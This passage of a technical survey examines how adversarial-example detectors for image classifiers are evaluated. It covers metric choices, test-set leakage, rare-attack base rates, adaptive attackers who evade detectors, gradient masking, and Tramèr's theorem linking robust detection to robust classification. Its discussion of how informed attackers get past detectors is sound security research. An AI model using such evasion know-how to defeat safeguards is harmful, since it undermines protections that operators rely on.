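A detector usually performs best on the kind of attack it trained on. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) showed why with a small experiment in *MEAD*. They drew 600 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds, trained a small neural network to separate them, and attacked it with PGD in two ways. One version maximised the usual training error, which pushed points into the wrong cloud. The other maximised the network's uncertainty, which moved points towards the boundary between the two clouds.

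An SVM with an RBF kernel was trained to detect one version of the attack and tested on the other. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 62% in one direction and from 87% to 63% in the other. An SVM trained on both versions scored 66.3% on the first and 79.8% on the second, which was worse on each than a detector trained on that version alone.

Yang and colleagues' comparisons provide a measure for real images. Averaged over four training attacks, the accuracy of four detectors changed as follows:

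| Detector | Same attack | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics, SVM | 98.1% | 96.9% |
| Image statistics, XGBoost | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Cost of a second attack | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| Patterns of active network units | 98.5% | 84.9% |

The method based on active units nearly matches XGBoost on familiar attacks but falls 10 points behind on others. The loss is slightly larger than the right-hand column shows, because that column includes a mixed test set containing the training attack. The largest drop described earlier was in Craighero and colleagues' tests, where LID's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.31 when it was trained on FGSM instead of BIM.

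The direction of the mismatch between training and test attacks also matters. The detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* transferred well from a stronger, iterative attack to a weaker, single-step one, but not the other way round. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test, training on PGD alone and testing on four other attacks without retraining. *NeuroTrace* (2026) reports results from training on many attacks separately and does not call them "attack-agnostic", since the detector has seen every attack in training.

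Granese and colleagues also propose a stricter score. They attack each image in several ways and count it as detected only if the detector catches every successful version. A detector that independently caught each of four attacks 90% of the time would catch all four only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). On CIFAR-10, KD+BU had an average AUC of about 0.70 to 0.74 against each of four versions of PGD limited by the total change to the image, but its AUC against all four together was 0.51.

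### One detector, several scores

The same detector can get different scores depending on how accuracy is defined. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images, and it protects a network that classifies 90% of clean images correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's accuracy is 95%. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) also reports an end-to-end accuracy, which counts a clean image as a success only if the detector accepts it and the network classifies it correctly. If false alarms are equally common on correctly and incorrectly classified images, 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of clean images succeed, and the end-to-end accuracy is about 90%, five points lower.

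Reporting only the AUC can hide a high false alarm rate. In Granese and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, the best of five detectors, NSS, had an average AUC of 0.718, but it flagged 66.1% of clean images when its threshold was set to catch 95% of attacks.

The choice of measure can also change which detector ranks higher. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing had a higher AUC than MagNet (0.664 against 0.646), but it also had a higher false alarm rate when set to catch 95% of attacks (73.6% against 69.7%).

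### Test designs that raise the score

Information can leak from the training set into the test set when both contain versions of the same image. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 6,000 clean images and 6,000 attacked ones, six made from each of the first 1,000 images, and divided them into two halves. Shuffling such a collection before dividing it can put versions of the same image in both halves. A classifier could then flag a test image because it recognises the picture from an attacked version in the training half, without having learned to detect attacks.

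This classifier would catch 96.9% of the attacked images, because each has five other attacked versions, and at least one of them is almost always in the training half. It would wrongly flag nearly all clean copies of the 1,000 attacked pictures but none of the other 5,000 clean images, for a false alarm rate of about 16%. Its accuracy would be about 90%. Feature squeezing can't benefit from this overlap because it only applies a threshold to one score, but a forest or k-nearest neighbours with richer features might. Keeping all versions of a picture on the same side of the split removes the problem.

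When each image has only one attacked copy, putting one in the training set and the other in the test set can lower the score instead of raising it, as it does for k-nearest neighbours on raw pixels. Yang and colleagues divided their 500 pairs of clean and jailbreak images at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and mention no step to keep pairs together. Without such a step, about four in five test images would have their partner in the training set.

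If attacked images keep unrounded pixel values, a problem Bonnet and colleagues warned about, a detector can identify them from that alone. The average distance to the nearest whole brightness level would be 0 for clean images and about 0.25 for attacked ones, so a decision tree with one split would separate them perfectly, however small the attack. Experimenters should save and reload both classes in the same file format, then check that the attacks still fool the network.

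Counting failed attacks can raise or lower the reported detection rate. Suppose 600 of 1,000 attacked images fool the network. A detector based on noise might catch 420 of these and all 400 failures, so its rate would be 82% with failures counted and 70% without them. A detector based on class scores might catch 540 of the successes but only 40 of the failures, because the network's scores for failures look normal. Its rate would be 58% with failures counted and 90% without them. Uelwer et al. counted failed attacks, and their SVM did worst on FGSM, the attack that failed most often on VGG19 and ResNet18. Aldahdooh et al., Craighero et al. and Granese et al. exclude failed attacks.

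Craighero and colleagues also leave out clean images that the network misclassifies. This can make the false alarm rate look low, because such images often resemble attacks. Suppose a network is 65% accurate, and a detector flags 5% of the clean images it classifies correctly and 40% of those it misclassifies. The published false alarm rate would be 5%, but users would see a rate of about 17% across all clean images.

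Even without any of these problems, a high detection rate may not hold up in later tests. Carlini and Wagner found that many published detectors missed attacks even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and attackers who know about it are harder to catch.

### When attacks are rare

Most of these studies test on equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, or close to it. In ordinary use, nearly all inputs are clean, so even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If a share p of inputs is attacked, the detection rate is D and the false alarm rate is F, the share of alarms that are correct is

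precision = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F].

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacked. A detector with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of them. With a 5% false alarm rate, it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct. With a 0.1% false alarm rate, it flags about 100 clean inputs, and about 49% of its alarms are correct. On a balanced test set, 95% of its alarms would be correct at the 5% false alarm rate and 99.9% at the 0.1% rate.

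The false alarm rate can matter more than the detection rate. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests on MNIST, NIC caught 99.8% of attacks but wrongly flagged 10.1% of clean inputs, while MagNet caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 0.2%. If 1 input in 1,000 were an attack, about 1% of NIC's alarms would be correct, compared with 28% of MagNet's.

Small test sets can't measure false-alarm rates as low as 0.1%. *NeuroTrace* tests each CIFAR-10 attack on 200 clean and 200 attacked images, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.5%. Even with no false alarms among 200 clean images, the true rate could be as high as 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms.

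## Attackers who know about the detector, and the limit on robust detection

Suppose 1,000 changes to a picture would each fool the target model within the perturbation budget, and a detector flags 990 of them. If an attacker who doesn't know about the detector is equally likely to produce any of the 1,000, the detector catches the attack 99% of the time. An attacker who knows about the detector looks for one of the other ten, and the detector misses the attack if that search succeeds.

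A detection rate measured against attackers unaware of the detector is an average over the changes that the tested attacks happen to produce. To stop an informed attacker, the detector has to flag every change that fools the model, because the attacker needs only one that it misses. A detector can therefore catch nearly 100% of attacks by unaware attackers and none by informed ones. Most published rates for classical detectors, including the 97.8% to 98.4% accuracy of Yang and colleagues' SVM, come from tests against unaware attackers.

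### Ten detectors re-examined in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their papers had reported, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Fully informed attackers evaded all ten. Five gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

Protection here means the increase in the average L2 change that an attack needs. The table covers five of the detectors. Where it gives two percentages, the first is the detection rate and the second is the false alarm rate.

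| Detector | Unaware attacker | L2 change needed when informed, MNIST | L2 change needed when informed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.05 | 0.169 |
| Extra "adversarial" category | MNIST 98.5%; CIFAR-10 70% / 40% | 2.26 | less than 5% higher |
| Neural detector on an inner layer | CIFAR-10 81% / 28% | – | 0.227 |
| Density of nearby training images | worked on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 | 3.81 | – |
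| Uncertainty under dropout | MNIST 75%; CIFAR-10 95% | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Linear SVMs on inner layers | MNIST 62% / 37%; CIFAR-10 56% / 40% | – | – |

The linear SVMs form Li and Li's cascade, and the figures are for its first stage. Li and Li found that this stage could clear most normal images without error, but they used an older attack and ImageNet images. Carlini and Wagner also report false alarm rates of 92% and 98% for the whole cascade. These rates probably don't apply to Li and Li's design, because Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage does, whereas the original rejects an image only if every stage does.

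The density and uncertainty features come from Feinman and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner regard the density detector as essentially a k-nearest-neighbours classifier on a network's features. On CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images had a higher density than their clean originals, whereas the detector relies on attacked images having a lower one. Carlini and Wagner tested density and uncertainty separately, each with a threshold, so their results don't cover the logistic regression that combines the two.

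Keeping the density detector's details secret would not have helped much. An attacker who had only 5% of the MNIST training data, none of it shared with the defender, evaded the detector with changes no larger than those of a fully informed attacker.

The uncertainty detector held up best. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had to make changes more than six times as large to evade it, although the changes were still invisible to people. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on this detector failed. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples, and it would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. Their next attack succeeded 98% of the time.

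### Defenders' own tests

Some researchers now test their own detectors against informed attackers. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) does this for two SVM-based detectors. One puts an SVM with an RBF kernel on a network's last hidden layer. The other is DNR, the multi-layer design from *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019) that Aldahdooh and colleagues included in their comparison. Both reject an image if no category scores above a threshold, which should catch images unlike the training data.

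FADER replaces the SVMs with small neural networks to save time. On CIFAR-10, the multi-layer version compares each image with 900 stored points instead of 25,555. Crecchi and colleagues tuned the SVMs and set every detector to reject 10% of clean images.

The results are plotted as accuracy against attack size, and an attacked image counts as a success for the defence if the system rejects it or labels it correctly. Against both kinds of attacker, all the detectors lost accuracy more slowly than the unprotected network. Their accuracy even rose at first, because slightly altered images landed far from any training data and the detectors rejected them. With larger changes, the attacked images landed among images of another category, and the detectors accepted them.

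In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) report results for attackers who know about their detector and attackers who don't. The detector checks whether a network's layers are consistent with each other and whether the network's answer stays stable when the image changes slightly. The detector itself uses small neural networks, so it isn't a classical classifier. On CIFAR-10, its AUC against unaware attackers ranged from 0.96 to above 0.99.

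Their second measure is the share of correctly classified images on which an attack fails because the network keeps the right label or the detector flags the image. With a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, attacks failed on 97.6% of images when the attacker ignored the detector, but on only 21% to 23% when the attacker targeted both the network and the detector. Part of the difference comes from the attack method, because the attack that ignored the detector relied on queries and did not use gradients. It still fooled the unprotected network on about 94% of images.

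The same paper tested two nearest-neighbour detectors against attackers who did not know about them. The detectors' AUCs on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, so they were weak even when attackers were not trying to evade them.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked a logistic regression trained on a network's activations, a simplified Mahalanobis detector, and their own detector, which is a second deep network that checks the first one's answer. They aimed each attack at the detector under test, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the AUC, then the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten categories.

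| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.03 / 0% | 0.08 / 0% | 0.37 / 0% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0.01 / 0% | 0.16 / 1.4% | 0.12 / 0.2% |
| Second network | 0.79 / 38.8% | 0.81 / 41.7% | 0.80 / 46.9% |

An AUC of 0.03 means that the logistic regression nearly always scored an attacked image as less likely to be adversarial than a clean one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report no results for attackers unaware of the detector. For a rough comparison, the full Mahalanobis detector had average AUCs of 0.88 to 0.998 in Craighero and colleagues' tests, which used unaware attackers and different networks.

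The second network did better because it had trained on attacks aimed at itself. Without that training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01 in one comparison. The protection also depended on how the attacker measured the change. When attacks had an L2 limit of 3.0, the second network caught 2.7% of them on CIFAR-10 but 62% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. A limit of 8/255 on each pixel value allows an L2 change of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, well below 3.0, but up to 5.2 on a standard STL-10 picture of 96 × 96 pixels.

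### Does the lack of a gradient protect a detector?

Trees, forests, boosted trees and k-nearest neighbours have no usable gradients, so an attacker who relies on gradients can't tell which small change would make an image look less suspicious to the detector. The attacker could still follow the network's gradients, but would then do no better than someone who didn't know about the detector. By this argument, a classical detector should be safer than a neural one.

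A detector is robust only if no allowed change to an image both fools the network and passes the detector. Hiding the detector's gradient makes such a change harder to find but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a decision tree flags any image whose roughness exceeds 0.10, and an attacked image has a roughness of 0.12. The tree's output is flat around 0.12, so its gradient doesn't show the attacker which way to change the image. But a version with a roughness of 0.09 would pass the detector, and if it still fools the network, an attacker can find it by trial and error or by using a smooth model that imitates the tree.

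Crecchi and colleagues ran into hidden gradients in their own tests. At distance r from a support vector, an RBF kernel has a slope of −2γr·exp(−γr²). When γr² reaches 20, the exponential is about two billionths, so the slope is close to zero. Their attack on the multi-layer SVM detector often got stuck in such flat regions, which would have made the detector look robust. They avoided this by calculating gradients on a smoother copy of the detector with a smaller γ. They also suggest checking that accuracy falls to zero as the allowed change grows, since an attacker with no limit could swap in a real picture from another category. If accuracy doesn't fall to zero, the attack has probably failed for technical reasons.

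Liu and colleagues' steganalysis detector seemed likely to resist gradient-based attacks, because it counts rounded pixel differences and passes them to an ensemble of linear classifiers. Its designers' best attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) reached 98.8% success with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and a 5% false alarm rate, but they replaced the ensemble with a small neural network trained on the same 686 features. Their result shows that the features give little protection, but they didn't test the original ensemble.

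Tree models without any neural network are also vulnerable. Grosse and colleagues attacked a decision tree for MNIST digits by using the tree's structure instead of gradients, and changed only about one pixel per image. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tested detectors of malicious software packages. At a 1% false alarm rate, disguising the packages lowered the random forest's detection rate from 90.5% to 12.1% and XGBoost's from 95.3% to 24.3%. These models detect malware, not adversarial examples, but their lack of gradients didn't protect them. Training on disguised packages made XGBoost considerably more robust.

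A missing gradient can still slow an attack, as it did for the surrogate detectors of Feldsar and colleagues, where the search took thousands of queries per image.

### A robust detector yields a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem limits how well any detector can do against informed attackers, whether it is neural or classical. Let g be the whole system, meaning the target model together with its detector. For an input x, g(x) is either a category or "reject". Let d be the distance that measures the attacker's changes. The system is robust on a clean input x with true category y, up to distance ε, if two conditions hold:

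- g(x) = y, so the system accepts the clean input and labels it correctly.
- For every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, g(x̂) is either y or "reject".

The theorem states that anyone who has g can build a classifier h that never rejects and is robust up to ε/2 on all the same inputs. Given an input x̂, which may be attacked, h works as follows:

1. If g accepts x̂, return the category that g gives it.
2. Otherwise, search all points within ε/2 of x̂ for a point x' that g accepts, and return g(x').
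3. If no such point exists, return a random category.

The proof that this works starts with a clean input x on which g is robust up to ε. An attacker moves x to x̂, with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2.

The search always finds a point because the clean input x is within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x, so h never outputs a guessed label.

The search may find some other accepted point x' first, but that point must have the right category too. By the triangle inequality,

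d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

Since x' is within ε of x, g(x') must be y or "reject". The search returns only accepted points, so g(x') = y. The same reasoning applies to step 1, where x' is x̂ itself. Therefore h returns y for every x̂ within ε/2 of x.

Suppose a system is robust to changes of up to 8 brightness levels in a picture of a stop sign. If an attacker changes the picture by up to 4 levels, the original is within 4 levels of the result. Every picture within 4 levels of the result is within 8 levels of the original, so the system labels it "stop" or rejects it. Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a message repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect two flipped bits in a group but correct only one.

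The classifier h is far too slow to use. With a limit of 4 levels, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can be set to up to nine levels, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates. But h needs no training data beyond what g used, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. If so, a claim of robust detection at ε deserves as much scepticism as a claim of robust classification at ε/2.

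The reverse also holds. Given a classifier robust up to ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. If an attacker moves x to a point x̂ at most ε away, their midpoint is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels the midpoint correctly. If the classifier mislabels x̂, that label differs from the midpoint's, and the detector rejects x̂. This detector also rejects every clean input on which the classifier isn't robust.

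Methods with mathematical guarantees come close to this factor of two. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a detector with a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255.

### Checking a claimed detection rate

To use the theorem as a check, Tramèr converts published rates into robust accuracy with detection, the share of inputs on which the system is robust:

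robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + miss rate + target model's error on clean inputs).

In Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the LID detector caught 99.2% of PGD attacks with a budget of 16/255, with a false alarm rate below 2%. If that detection rate held against informed attackers and the network misclassified 10% of clean images, robust accuracy would be at least 1 − (0.02 + 0.008 + 0.10), or about 87%. The theorem would then give a classifier that is right on 87% of images under any attack up to 8/255. The best classifier that Tramèr cites reached 79% at only 4/255. LID's detection rate is much more likely to fall sharply against an informed attacker than to reflect an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification, particularly as LID caught only 30% of transferred attacks in the same tests.

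Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and the claimed results of 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best available in 2021. The table lists six that appear in earlier comparisons.

| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
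| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Of these six, only *The Odds are Odd* passes the check. Passing shows only that a claim wouldn't imply a record result, not that the claim is true.

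The check can also show that a detector was tested against informed attacks that were too weak. One detector in the survey missed at most 19% of informed attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4.0, at a false alarm rate of 20%. Combined with a 5% error on clean images, these rates imply a classifier with 56% accuracy at a budget of 2.0, where the best classifier reached 10%. Tramèr concludes that a stronger attack would probably break the detector.

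The more recent results don't give the same reason for suspicion. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's second network let through 57% of informed attacks on CIFAR-10, which implies about 30% accuracy at 4/255, far below the 79% record. Yun and colleagues combined their detector with a network trained to resist attacks, and report that informed attacks failed on at least 93% of the images that the network had classified correctly. If that network was right on 80% to 90% of clean images, and the detector flagged 5% of them, the implied accuracy at 4/255 is about 70% to 79%, which would be very good but not impossible.

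### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover attackers who ignore the detector. A detector could catch every attack now in use and still fail to meet the definition of robustness because of a single change that nobody has tried. Such a detector would be useful against attackers who rely on standard tools and don't adapt them.

The proof also depends on d being a true distance. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover stickers placed on part of an image, because the usual measure of their size breaks the triangle inequality. It also doesn't cover some changes to network traffic. If an attacker can add packets to a connection but not remove them, a search that starts from the attacked connection may be unable to reach the clean one. For text, the number of replaced words is a distance, so a detector robust to four replacements would yield a classifier robust to two. That no longer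 follows if only near-synonyms are allowed, since a synonym of a synonym may have a different meaning.

The theorem also doesn't measure the attacker's effort. A detector that takes a month to evade counts as no more robust than one that takes a second, though the difference could matter a great deal in practice. Detectors can also force attackers to make larger changes, as dropout uncertainty did. But claims that a detector makes attacks harder also need testing against informed attackers. Grosse and colleagues reported that on one of their three datasets, their extra category made attackers change the input by 150% more. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST, an informed attacker had to change the input by only about 10% more.
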